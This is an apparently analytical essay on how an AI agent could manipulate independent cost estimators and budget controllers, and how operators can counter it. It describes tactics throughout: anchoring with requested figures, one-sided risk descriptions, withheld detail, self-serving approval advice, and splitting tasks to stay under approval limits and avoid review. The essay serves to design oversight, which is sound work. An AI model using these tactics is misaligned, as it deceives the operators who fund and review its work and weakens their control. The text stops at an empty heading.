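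A search of research preprints found no direct test in which an agent could manipulate an independent cost estimator. The search did not cover news or the wider web, so such a test may exist. Running one would be fairly cheap, because the agent would have to fix a bug only if the experimenter also wanted to measure cost inflation. Otherwise, it could just write repeated requests for the same bug. In one group, the budget would depend on the estimate. In the other, the agent would receive a fixed budget and a neutral sentence of equal length. If the estimate varied between drafts about as much as the cost varies between runs, 22 drafts in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting inflation by a third, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

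## The wording of the task description

Since the early 2000s, software researchers have tested how the wording of a specification changes people's estimates of the effort required. They ask two groups to estimate the same work, change the text that one group reads, and compare the estimates. An agent's task description is the same sort of text, so these experiments give a first idea of which kinds of wording shift an estimate and by how much.

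The table collects results from three sources. Slides by Jørgensen (2008), *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, supply the laboratory figures in hours, without sample sizes. They also supply the medians from a field experiment that Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) published under nearly the same title, in which they paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. The figures in weeks are averages from Gren and Berntsson Svensson (2021), in *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?*

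| Change to the text | Who estimated | Without the change | With the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer suggests 1,000 hours | Professionals, laboratory | 456 hours | 555 hours | +22% |
| Customer suggests 50 hours | Professionals, laboratory | 456 hours | 99 hours | −78% |
| Client mentions a very low budget | Companies, field | 956 hours | 724 hours | −24% |
| Irrelevant detail added | Professionals, laboratory | 20 hours | 39 hours | +95% |
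| Same text on 7 pages instead of 1 | Students, laboratory | 117 hours | 173 hours | +48% |
| Same text on 12 pages instead of 3 | Companies, field | 295 hours | 330 hours | +12% |
| Client sets a three-week deadline | Companies, field | 214 hours | 142 hours | −34% |
| A fifth requirement added, marked as excluded | Students | 4.43 weeks | 9.41 weeks | +112% |
| Two requirements added to eight, marked as excluded | Practitioners | 4.62 weeks | 8.33 weeks | +80% |

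### A suggested number

Jørgensen told the professionals that the customer who gave the figures of 1,000 and 50 hours knew very little about the effort involved, and that they should not let his expectations affect their estimates. Afterwards, none of them felt that the figure had affected them much, and most claimed that it had not affected them at all. Psychologists call the effect of a stated number on people's estimates anchoring. Gren and Berntsson Svensson report that Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) had also found it in *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, and that the early studies of irrelevant information had only about 20 participants each.

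The low figure was much more powerful than the high one. On a logarithmic scale, it pulled the average estimate 69 percent of the way towards itself, while the high figure managed 25 percent. A requesting agent usually wants a higher estimate, so the weaker pull is the relevant one. If an estimator sees the agent's request r, and λ is the fraction of the way that the request pulls the estimate, the estimate becomes

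ĉ′ = ĉ^(1 − λ) × r^λ

In the bug-fixing example, asking for 3 million tokens instead of 2 million gained the agent nothing. That holds only if the estimator doesn't receive the request. If it does, and λ is 0.25, a request for 2 million raises the estimate from 1.2 million to 1.36 million and the ceiling from 1.5 million to 1.7 million. A request for 3 million raises the ceiling to 1.89 million. An operator can prevent this by withholding the requested figure from the estimator until the estimate is final.

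The effect was weaker in the field. There a low budget figure lowered the median estimate by 24 percent, which Jørgensen and Grimstad did not find statistically significant, although it is described as significant in the earlier slides. The middle half of all estimates for that project ranged from 649 to 1,316 hours. With that much variation, a 24 percent difference between two groups of 23 companies is close to the threshold of significance. In his 2011 review of the experiment, published under the same title, Aranda notes that most of the effects were considerably weaker than those in laboratory studies, including his own.

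Jørgensen suggests that people in laboratories may rely on surface cues because they have little time, and that they often work alone and without the right expertise. The companies expected to spend between 40 and 200 hours on their five estimates. A language model that reads a description once and returns a figure seems closer to the seminar participants than to the companies, but it may not make the same errors as people.

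### Irrelevant detail and length

Gren and Berntsson Svensson studied requirements that remain in a specification although nobody will implement them. In the first experiment, Gren, Berntsson Svensson and Unterkalmsteiner (2017) divided 150 students into three groups. One group estimated four requirements and another estimated five. The third group saw all five but was told that the last should not be implemented. Its estimates should have matched those for four requirements, but they were higher than the estimates for five.

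Two repetitions with 299 more students gave the same result. Across all 449 students, the average estimate was 4.43 weeks for four requirements, 5.87 for five and 9.41 for five with one excluded. Including the extra requirement added about 1.4 weeks, while listing it as excluded added about 5. The pattern also held for 75 practitioners who estimated eight or ten requirements from their own companies. Their average for the plain list of eight was 4.62 weeks, and colleagues later implemented those eight in 3.5 weeks.

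The last experiment took place during the ordinary work of five development teams. A contact at each company marked some items in the team's real backlog as obsolete, without telling the team that this was part of a study. When about 10 percent of the backlog was marked, teams overestimated the work by 22 to 37 percent. When about 20 percent was marked, the reported overestimates were 36 to 63 percent in seven of eight sprints (short work periods planned one at a time). In interviews, the teams could not explain why their estimates had been too high.

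Gren and Berntsson Svensson conclude that the overestimate is roughly twice the share of obsolete items. The evidence for a factor of two is weak, though the direction of the effect is much better supported. Their model's 95 percent intervals run from zero to about 90 percent. One sprint has a reported overestimate of 47 percent, but its estimated and actual hours are 589 and 590. One team also overestimated by 46 percent in a sprint with no obsolete items.

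Gren and Berntsson Svensson suggest that the excluded items anchor people on a larger system, and that visible changes in a specification make people expect the project to change again. The second reaction may be reasonable, since a project that has already dropped features may well change again. For an operator, telling an estimator to ignore a passage is a poor substitute for deleting it.

Length clearly affected students' estimates but had little, if any, effect on companies' estimates. Both experiments varied the page count only by changing spacing, margins and font size. A language model that receives plain text has no page count, but it may still give a higher estimate when the text itself is longer.

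### True statements that mislead

The three-week deadline produced the only large and significant change that Jørgensen and Grimstad found in their field study. It lowered estimates by a third, even though a rushed schedule should, if anything, increase the effort. *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, their separate summary of the study, concludes that professional conditions greatly reduce the effect of wholly irrelevant text, but that text relevant to the work can still have a large effect if it misleads about the effort required.

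An agent can inflate an estimate by mentioning risks selectively. Suppose a bug fix normally takes 1 million tokens, but there is a 20 percent chance that the fault will spread to several modules, which would take another million. The fix then takes 1.2 million tokens on average. The agent's description mentions that the fault might spread but omits the evidence that this is unlikely. An estimator that assumes a 60 percent chance will arrive at 1.6 million, which is a third too high. Checking the description's facts would not reveal the problem, because every sentence in it is true.

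An operator can require the agent to give a probability for each risk it describes, then record which risks occur. If the risks that the agent puts at 60 percent occur only 20 percent of the time, the operator will be able to see after enough requests that the agent overstates them. The operator can't use the record to find reassuring facts that the agent never mentioned. The method also fails if the agent can make a risk come true, for example by editing modules that it could have left alone.

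### Recommendations to a separate controller

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) tests how a few words of advice affect a language model that approves spending. Ramp sells spend-management software, so its conclusion that spending control belongs outside the agent suits its business. Ramp ran GPT-5.4 as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified issues, with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task.

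Ramp first tried to make agents attend to their budgets by adding a running balance to the prompt, with a warning that the task would fail if the agent overspent. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither spending nor success changed noticeably. Grading the agents on token efficiency made no difference either. Ramp then gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns. An operator who relies on requests may therefore have to force the agent to make them.

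When Ramp forced a choice at the token limit, the agent approved its own extension 97 percent of the time if approval was the default, and 79 percent of the time if the two options were presented equally. The way the operator presented the choice therefore accounted for 18 percentage points. The agent had no reason to refuse, because refusing meant abandoning the task.

Ramp next gave the decision to a separate controller model. The controller received the task, the tokens used, the files modified, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress. A correct approval scored 1, a wrong approval scored 0, and a denial always scored ½, so the controller should approve whenever the chance of success exceeded ½. Six models each judged the same 100 cases, 50 in which the agent would succeed with more budget and 50 in which it would fail.

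With no advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the better choice in 65 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 67 percent. The other four controllers scored between 49 and 56 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in a sample of 100 cases. The accuracies in Ramp's table for the two kinds of task imply that each controller approved between 53 and 59 percent of cases, which contradicts Ramp's statement that four of the six approved in almost every case.

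Ramp then added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was either always right or always wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy was 56 percent without the recommendation, 98 percent with the right one and 6 percent with the wrong one. A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly.

These figures show how reliable an adviser must be to be worth hearing. If a share q of the advice is right, the controller's accuracy is q × good + (1 − q) × bad. Setting this equal to its accuracy without advice gives the break-even share:

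q = (no advice − bad) / (good − bad)

That is (56 − 6)/(98 − 6), or 54 percent, for GPT-5.4 Mini and (67 − 34)/(90 − 34), or 59 percent, for Opus 4.7. An adviser who is right two times in three would improve the decisions of all six models.

An agent that wants tokens always recommends approval, whereas Ramp's bad advice erred in both directions, recommending denial for tasks that would succeed and approval for tasks that would fail. On the balanced cases, always recommending approval is right exactly half the time and gives no information about which tasks will succeed. Ramp doesn't report results by direction, so the approval rates in the last column are calculated by assuming that each controller follows both kinds of recommendation equally often.

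| Controller | Accuracy: no / bad / good advice | Break-even share | Approvals with no advice | Approvals if the adviser always favours approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 / 6 / 98% | 54% | 56% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 / 20 / 84% | 45% | 59% | 82% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 65 / 20 / 100% | 56% | 55% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 54 / 18 / 98% | 45% | 56% | 90% |
| Opus 4.6 | 55 / 52 / 64% | 25% | 53% | 56% |
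| Opus 4.7 | 67 / 34 / 90% | 59% | 55% | 78% |

Under the same assumption, no controller's accuracy would change by more than 5 points, because the extra correct approvals would roughly offset the extra wrong ones. An operator who watched only accuracy on a balanced test would miss the increase in wrong approvals. GPT-5.4 Mini would fund 47 of the 50 tasks that were going to fail, compared with 25 without advice.

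Opus 4.6 resists this best, but it also gains least from good advice. The colleague in Ramp's prompt was not the agent requesting the money, and a controller might give the advice less weight if told that it came from that agent. Ramp says its findings held when it varied the adviser's authority, but it gives no figures.

Numbers affected the controllers' decisions even more than opinions did. When Ramp supplied each task's actual probability of success, all six controllers decided all 100 cases correctly. Ramp reports no tests with false probabilities, but controllers that rely so completely on the true figure would probably follow a false one too. An operator should let only a trusted source supply the probability.

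### Descriptions that change the true cost

In all these experiments the text changed while the work stayed the same. But an AI agent takes its instructions from the description, so changing the text can also change the work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured the size of this effect. Its author, Jakub Smékal, wrote twelve descriptions for each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks and had the Kimi K3 model work from each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

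The full specification had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of who needs the change and why), acceptance scenarios (concrete cases that the fix must pass), requirements and edge cases. Cutting it to a header and the user story raised the cost by 29.7 percent on average and did not measurably change the agent's success rate. The 90 percent interval for the increase runs from 5.1 to 58.7 percent, and the 95 percent interval just includes zero. The cost rose by between 13 and 24 percent on four tasks and by 115 percent on the fifth. Without the fifth task, the average increase would be about 18 percent. Because the test covered one model and five tasks, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

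Longer descriptions therefore reduced the resources the work needed here, whereas people in the laboratory had taken a longer specification to mean more work. The full specifications ran from 563 to 938 tokens, and the short versions from 109 to 149. An estimator that treated length as a sign of task size would rank them in the wrong order. Length alone doesn't explain the savings, though. Of the eleven realistic descriptions, the raw output of the failing tests, which has no explanatory structure, led to the lowest resource use at low effort on four of the five tasks.

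This complicates the definition of true cost, because a competent agent uses more resources when it has less information. If the agent writes a description with little detail and then works from it, it causes cost inflation. In a single run, that inflation would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between repeated runs, which is typically a factor of 1.34 here.

If the agent instead keeps the details to itself and gives the estimator only the less detailed description, the estimate rises but the number of tokens the task needs does not. Suppose the estimator adds 29.7 percent for the missing detail, which is the correct adjustment for the text it was given. The estimate for the bug then rises from 1.2 million to 1.56 million tokens, and the ceiling from 1.5 million to 1.95 million, which is nearly everything the agent asked for.

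An operator can avoid rewarding omissions by sending back incomplete descriptions instead of giving them higher cost estimates. The acceptance scenarios are the best candidate for a compulsory section, because removing them increased the number of turns by 7 percent and no other section had a consistent effect on its own. The effect on cost was less certain, at 11.6 percent with an interval that included zero.

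The operator should also fix the thinking effort, because if the estimate doesn't specify it, the agent can change the cost much more by choosing the effort level than by choosing the wording. Going from low to maximum effort raised the average cost per run from $0.117 to $0.561, nearly a factor of five. By comparison, the most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort and 1.61 times as much at maximum effort.

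### Rewriting the description before the estimate

Warning or training an estimator to resist misleading wording has limits. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017), a review of 65 articles, reports that warnings, explanations of a bias and brief feedback rarely work, and that extended training can be very expensive. The review also describes redesigning the task to remove some of what triggers the bias.

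Training can reduce anchoring. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen asked 410 developers about their own coding productivity, after a question that mentioned either a very low or a very high figure. Without training, the high-figure group's average answer was 6.6 times the low-figure group's. Among developers who had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on bias, it was 3.1 times as high. These averages exclude the most extreme answers. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not assign developers to the workshop at random. The study also measured estimates of productivity rather than cost, and a high productivity figure means a low cost.

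Rewriting the description is a redesign, as Mohanani and colleagues use the term. Each of four ways to rewrite it discards some useful information.

A fixed template gives every request the same sections in the same order, with a length limit for each. It leaves little room for irrelevant detail, and missing information shows up as an empty field. Smékal's results suggest that the template can be short. Removing the requirements, assumptions, edge cases, key entities or success criteria one at a time changed the cost by −5.4 to −2.4 percent, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

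However, those comparisons were between versions of the same task. A long list of edge cases may still help an estimator judge that one bug is harder than another, and a template without a section for edge cases leaves out that information, along with any other evidence its designer did not foresee. The agent also still writes the entries, so it can fill a field for risks selectively, as described above.

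Jørgensen considers removing misleading and irrelevant information the only really effective way to keep it from influencing estimates. He proposes that someone other than the estimators remove it from the specification. The estimators would produce a figure from the shortened version, then read the less relevant material and adjust the figure only for very good reasons. Anyone who knows the desired outcome would stay out of the estimation. With AI agents, a separate program could prepare the shortened version, provided it removes the requester's budget figures and opinions but keeps technical numbers such as error codes and counts of failing tests.

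Deleting the agent's forecast should lose little accuracy. The best forecasts that Bai and colleagues recorded would reduce the typical error by about 8 percent compared with quoting the average for every task. An estimator that saw those forecasts would gain that much accuracy on honest requests, but if it moved a quarter of the way towards a request for 2 million, its estimate for the bug fix would rise by 14 percent.

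Deleting opinions can reduce accuracy more. If an adviser were right 70 percent of the time and erred in both directions, Ramp's figures imply that GPT-5.4 Mini would reach 70 percent accuracy with the advice and 56 percent without it. Opus 4.7 would lose 6 points without the advice. An adviser who always recommends approval offers no such benefit. Deletion also does little against relevant but misleading statements, because a filter that deleted everything relevant would leave nothing to estimate. Jørgensen and Grimstad found such statements to be the more serious problem in the field.

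The estimator, or a second model working for it, can summarise the task in neutral language and base the estimate on the summary alone. This removes tone, emphasis and padding but keeps factual claims, so the claim that a fault "may touch several modules" remains, perhaps with less emphasis. The summary may also drop the concrete cases and exact error messages that reduce the work a task requires, and the estimate would then be for a vaguer task than the one the agent will perform.

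A restatement of the task is more independent if the estimator writes it from material that the agent did not produce. For a bug, the operator can run the failing tests and give the estimator their output, which was 483 to 983 tokens long in Smékal's five tasks. The estimator then misses anything the agent learned by inspecting the code, including real complications that the test output doesn't show. This method also works only when such evidence exists before work on the task begins.

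**Averaging over paraphrases.** The estimator can reword the description several times, estimate each version and take the average. Suppose that equivalent wordings produce estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms. An agent that can see the estimates for ten drafts and submit the draft with the highest estimate gains about 1.54 standard deviations on average, which raises the estimate by 36 percent. Rewording the chosen draft removes most of the advantage its phrasing had by chance. Averaging over nine versions also reduces the remaining random variation to a third. Hiding estimates from the agent until it has committed to a draft would prevent this selection.

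Averaging over paraphrases does not correct for content that every paraphrase preserves, such as a suggested number or a one-sided list of risks. It can also blur distinctions that affect the cost, such as the one between a fault that occurs "intermittently" and one that occurs under a known condition. The expense of averaging depends on how the estimator works. Nine readings of a short text cost little, but if the estimator also inspected the code each time, at 6 percent of the task's cost (roughly the upper limit for GPT-5.2's forecasts), nine estimates would cost more than half as much as the task.

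## The way the work is divided into tasks

Paraphrasing the agent's text does not change how the work is divided, because a paraphrase of a five-step plan still has five steps. The agent can present the bug fix as one job, as five steps of one job, or as five separate requests. If it does the work the same way, the fix uses 1.2 million tokens in each case. The estimates can still differ, because people and language models judge a list of steps differently from a single job, and because margins, fixed charges and approval limits may apply to each declared piece.

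### Itemised and whole estimates

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it can happen. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States has a natural cause at 58 percent. Others judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. The effect is weaker when people judge frequency rather than probability.

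Psychologists call this kind of listing unpacking, and in 2004 Kruger and Evans applied it to time. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, reports that people in one of Kruger and Evans's experiments predicted their Christmas shopping would take more days if they first listed whom they were buying for. A higher itemised estimate isn't necessarily inflated, because people tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, cites the same work as evidence that unpacking reduces this error. But Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no such improvement when people unpacked a to-do list. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking led to longer estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than from missing knowledge.

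Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas also showed that the direction of the effect depends on which components the description names. Students estimated how many minutes they would need to format a document or to prepare for a date. The estimates for the date are averages that weight men and women equally.

| Task | Components named | Without them | With them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Slow: special characters | 8.5 min | 12.7 min | +50% |
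| Formatting | Quick: italics and boldface | 8.5 min | 6.2 min | −26% |
| Date | Early, untypical: taking off jogging clothes | 58 min | 74 min | +29% |
| Date | Late, untypical: putting on the chosen clothes | 58 min | 49 min | −15% |
| Date, new group | Early, typical: taking a shower | 49 min | 65 min | +32% |
| Date, new group | Late, typical: getting dressed | 49 min | 58 min | +18% |

The evidence that naming components can lower an estimate is stronger than the evidence that it can raise one. After an adjustment for the students' computer skills, naming the quick components lowered the formatting estimate by a statistically significant 35 percent, while naming the slow ones raised it by 18 percent, which was not significant. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that typical components have no effect, because the differences in the last two rows were not significant. But those differences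 are about as large as the ones for untypical components, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

An agent that writes its own plan chooses which steps to name. It may be able to raise the estimate by naming only the slow steps, or bring it under an approval limit by naming only the quick ones.

In those experiments each person gave one figure for the whole task. An estimator might instead price each step separately and add up the results. Psychologists tested this approach in three experiments on planning time, and each time people set aside less time for a whole task than for its subtasks combined, a result called the segmentation effect. The effect probably doesn't come from rounding, because it persisted when people marked their estimates on a time line instead of writing numbers.

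### Language models and the sum of the parts

Language models have shown a similar difference in a task unrelated to budgets. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), three models rated how exposed 19,281 job tasks are to AI, once as whole tasks and once through 99,157 subtasks. All three gave the whole tasks lower, rounder scores. The subtask scores correlated slightly better with actual AI adoption, at 0.74 against 0.70 for the whole-task scores. An estimator that ignores the parts of a task may therefore lose some accuracy.

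*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke the rules of probability in the same ways as people. The newest models are more consistent, but not uniformly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, such as a reported claim being true. Separate calls asked for probabilities that can be used to calculate the same answer, such as how likely the source is to be careful and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful.

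Direct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap was equivalent to about 9 points at a probability near one half. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers tended to be lower than the calculated ones, while those from Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to be higher. In the models with persistent gaps, most of the inconsistency varied from question to question, so an operator could not remove it with a single correction factor.

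The gaps nearly vanished in artificial problems that stated every number. They were largest when models had to judge several linked claims from verbal descriptions, which is closer to reading an agent's plan. But Potash's test uses a weighted average, in which errors can offset one another. A budget is a sum, so five estimates that are each slightly too high give a total that is too high.

Itemising doesn't guarantee a high estimate either, since the stage-by-stage forecasts that Bai and colleagues collected were still too low.

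### Margins on every piece

If every task gets a safety margin of 25 percent, dividing the work does not change the total margin, because a quarter of each part adds up to a quarter of the whole. But a fixed percentage suits few tasks, and an operator who sets each margin according to the task's uncertainty gives the agent a reason to divide the work.

Suppose a job has 16 independent subtasks, each costing 100,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 30,000, and that the costs follow a bell curve. In thousands of tokens, a budget that covers 90 percent of runs of one subtask is

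100 + 1.28 × 30 = 138.4

and sixteen such budgets come to 2,214. The standard deviation of the whole job is only 30 × √16 = 120, because cheap subtasks partly offset expensive ones. A single budget that covers 90 percent of runs of the whole job is therefore

1,600 + 1.28 × 120 = 1,754

The separate budgets are 26 percent larger for the same work. For n subtasks with standard deviation σ, and z = 1.28 for a 90 percent budget, the difference is

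zσ(n − √n)

which grows almost in proportion to n once there are many subtasks.

The agent benefits only if it can move unused tokens from one subtask to another. But if the operator forbids this, more than four in five honest jobs would stop at least once, because the chance that all sixteen subtasks stay within their own limits is 0.9¹⁶, or 19 percent. For 90 percent of jobs to finish without transfers, each subtask would need a limit of 174,000 tokens, raising the total to about 2.79 million.

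If the operator calculates one margin for the whole job, the agent gains nothing by dividing it. But the operator must then know how strongly the subtasks' token use is correlated, since something like an unfamiliar codebase may increase it for all of them. If the correlation between any two subtasks is 0.3, the standard deviation for the job rises to 281,000 tokens, and a budget that covers 90 percent of honest jobs has to be 1.96 million. An operator who assumed independence and granted 1.754 million would stop 29 percent of honest jobs instead of 10 percent.

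### Fixed charges and approval limits

An estimator's formula may add a fixed number of tokens per task for steps that every run includes, such as reading the instructions and exploring the codebase. Suppose this overhead is 100,000 tokens, and the other 1.1 million tokens in the bug fix estimate depend on the amount of work. If the agent declares the fix as one task, the estimate is 1.2 million tokens. If it declares the same work as five tasks, the overhead is counted five times, so the estimate rises to 1.6 million and the ceiling rises from 1.5 million to 2 million.

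This inflates the estimate only if the agent then does all five tasks in one run, because five separate runs would incur the startup overhead five times. Rounding can inflate the total in the same way. An estimator that rounds each figure up to the next 100,000 tokens would turn eight requests for 150,000 tokens each into a total of 1.6 million instead of 1.2 million.

An approval limit gives the agent a reason to split work even if the estimates add up correctly. With the earlier limit of 1 million tokens, the agent can avoid review by dividing the bug fix into two tasks of 0.6 million each. Its budgets still total 1.5 million, the same as for one approved task, but no reviewer gets a chance to reject the work.

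A 2006 Czech reform of public purchasing set such a limit. For contracts with an expected value below a threshold, officials could use a simplified procedure and choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least five. The threshold for construction was 20 million koruna, about $1 million. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contract values then clustered just below the new thresholds. There were about 1,364 more contracts there than the rest of the distribution would predict, equal to 11 percent of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners.

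The clustering was weakest for goods. Buyers can look up the price of computer hardware more easily than the right price for a road or a consulting project, so officials may have less room to choose a convenient figure when they buy goods. For AI agents, this suggests that approval limits are safer for standard tasks with known costs than for unusual ones.

The contract data don't show how officials got under the limit. They may have divided projects, but they could also have entered a lower value for an undivided project, since firms could bid more than the expected value. Czech rules required officials to estimate the value of the entire project rather than of each contract. Such a rule offers little protection if the requester also supplies that estimate.

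Avoiding review isn't always harmful. In Italian public works, similar manipulation reduced the number of bidders, but it also led to shorter projects, fewer delays and smaller cost overruns. An operator who sees a cluster of requests just under an agent's approval limit can therefore conclude that the limit affects behaviour, but can't tell from the cluster whether the extra discretion wastes money.

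### Declaring one job and running two

The agent can also declare one division of the work and follow another. This matters because the amount of rereading, the bulk of an agent's token use, depends on how long each run lasts. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens that all later turns read again, a run of n turns reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000n(n + 1)

tokens. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples its reading.

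A 40-turn job reads 1.64 million tokens. Suppose the agent instead stops after 20 turns and finishes in a fresh run, which takes 28 turns because the agent needs 8 to recover what it had learned. The two runs read 420,000 and 812,000 tokens, or 1.23 million in total, even though they take 48 turns instead of 40. An agent that declares one job and runs two therefore leaves 25 percent of an accurate one-job estimate unused, before any safety margin. Splitting the job saves tokens as long as recovery takes no more than 14 turns.

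These figures ignore caching, in which the model's provider stores recently processed text and charges much less when the agent sends it again. If rereading cost a tenth as much as reading new text, the cost saving would fall from 25 to about 11 percent. Even with this discount, Bai and colleagues found in a close study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work.

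It's debatable whether this counts as manipulation. If restarting uses fewer tokens, a competent agent would restart, so the job really needs 1.23 million tokens and the one-job estimate was too high from the beginning. An honest agent might also discover only halfway through that a restart would help. Letting the agent keep the tokens it saves rewards it for describing the longer job, but if the operator takes them all back, the agent has no reason to look for savings.

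An agent can also do the reverse. If it declares two jobs and runs one, it spends a third more than the estimate. This cost inflation again makes the estimate look too low.

### Why only a straight line prevents both splitting and merging

A fixed charge per task makes the estimate for several small tasks higher than for one large task. An allowance for rereading does the opposite, because one long run involves more rereading than several short ones. An operator who wants a formula that rewards neither splitting nor combining tasks has very few to choose from.

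Let f(x) be the estimate for a task of declared size x, and suppose the estimator looks at nothing else. The agent gains nothing by splitting a task of size a + b if

f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b)

and nothing by merging two tasks of sizes a and b if

f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b)

Both can hold for every pair of sizes only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A task twice as large then has exactly twice the estimate, one three times as large has three times the estimate, and the same reasoning covers every fraction. Because estimates can't be negative, a larger task never has a lower estimate than a smaller one, which rules out jumps between the fractions. The only remaining formula is

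f(x) = kx

for some constant k, a straight line through zero. It cannot include a fixed charge, a discount for large jobs or extra tokens for long runs.

Economists found a similar limit when they studied how to divide a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. Suppose that 100 is available, and one creditor is owed 100 and another 60. Equal division gives each creditor 50. If the larger creditor splits the claim into two claims of 50, each of the three claims receives 33.3, and that creditor gets 66.7 in total. Under a rule that makes every claimant bear an equal loss, claimants can gain by merging instead, because together they bear only one share of the loss. Proportional division gives the larger creditor 62.5 whether or not the claim is split. O'Neill (1982), de Frutos (1999), and Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2007) showed that, under fairly general conditions, only proportional rules prevent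 gains from both splitting and merging.

A straight-line estimate is less accurate when real costs follow a curve. In the rereading example, jobs of 10, 20 and 40 turns involve reading a total of 2.17 million tokens over 70 turns, an average of 31,000 per turn. A straight line with that slope gives the correct total but the wrong figure for each job.

| Length of job | Actual reading | Straight-line estimate | Error |
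|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 110,000 | 310,000 | +182% |
| 20 turns | 420,000 | 620,000 | +48% |
| 40 turns | 1,640,000 | 1,240,000 | −24% |

The formula prevents an agent from gaining by changing how the work is divided into tasks, but it still gives short jobs far more tokens than they need. With a 25 percent margin, an agent with a 10-turn job would receive more than three times what it needed, while an honest agent running the 40-turn job would stop at 1.55 million tokens, just before the end.

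The error is much smaller if the tasks are of similar length. For jobs of 20 and 28 turns, the best line by the same method is 22 percent too high for the shorter job and 11 percent too low for the longer one. An operator who requires tasks of roughly standard size therefore loses less accuracy by using a straight line, although some agents will have to divide their work in inconvenient places. The operator also needs a way to check the declared size, because a straight line does not stop an agent from overstating it.

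### Estimating the whole goal

The result applies to an estimator that treats every request separately. If the estimator knows that several requests serve the same goal, it can estimate the whole goal with a formula of any shape, then give each request a share in proportion to its size. For a goal of total size X, a request of size x receives

F(X) × x / X

where F can include fixed charges and rereading. However the agent divides the goal, the requests together receive F(X). In the example with a fixed charge, five requests would receive 1.2 million tokens in total instead of 1.6 million.

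If the work does need five separate runs, however, the fixed overhead of each run is necessary and the correct total is 1.6 million. With a single estimate of 1.2 million and the usual margin, the agent would receive 1.5 million, which is too little. Whole-goal estimates may also miss steps that a list of tasks would reveal. The operator must also take the goal from the user's original assignment, because an agent that defines its own goals can divide them as easily as it divides tasks.

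An estimator can also judge the cost both directly and item by item, and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a warning. Potash found that this works for probabilities, and the operator doesn't need to know the right answer to use it. The correlation between the gap and the error in the direct estimate ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 across models. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be right.

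The operator can't tell from the gap between the two answers which one to use. When Gemini's two answers differed widely, the one calculated from parts was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was more accurate on average. An operator would have to learn from finished tasks which answer is more accurate for a particular estimator.

### Letting the estimator divide the work

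If the estimator draws up its own list of steps, it keeps some of the benefit of itemising without letting the agent choose the items. But an estimator that hasn't inspected the code may divide the work badly, and inspecting the code takes additional resources.

A standard division of the work takes less effort. Bai and colleagues sorted the turns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases. Setup took 10 percent of the turns, exploring the code 30 percent, making the fix 34 percent, testing 17 percent and finishing up 10 percent. An estimator could use these phases for every bug and consider how that bug differs from the average in each phase. Its estimates would be less accurate for unusual work, such as a bug that takes days to reproduce and minutes to fix.

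The agent's division of the work is less risky if the estimator uses it only to allocate a total. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, the subtasks' time shares had to add up to 100 percent. Under that rule, an agent that adds a sixth step to its plan has to take that step's share from the other five. The agent can still shift tokens to an early step and then ask for more when later steps run short, so the total has to cover the whole job, not just the steps completed so far.

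### Linking related requests

The operator can stop an agent from avoiding review by applying the approval limit to the running total of related requests. In the example, the first request for 0.6 million tokens passes, but the second goes to a reviewer because it brings the total to 1.2 million. By then the agent may have used the first budget, and the reviewer faces the same pressure to approve more as after any low first bid. The operator can reduce this pressure by asking for all the requests planned for a goal before granting the first.

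Linking can also send honest requests to a reviewer. Suppose an agent fixes ten unrelated bugs in the same codebase, each with an estimate of 0.3 million tokens. If the operator links requests by codebase, the fourth takes the total over the limit of 1 million, and seven of the ten go to a reviewer. If the operator instead links them by the user's original bug report, all ten are approved automatically. Linking by bug report is more accurate, but it depends on the agent being unable to file its own reports.

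## The record of past usage

Once an operator has linked an agent's requests, it can start the next estimate from what each earlier job consumed. To inflate a metered record, the agent has to use more tokens, and whether it benefits depends on how much the extra usage increases its later budgets.

### What a wasted token returns

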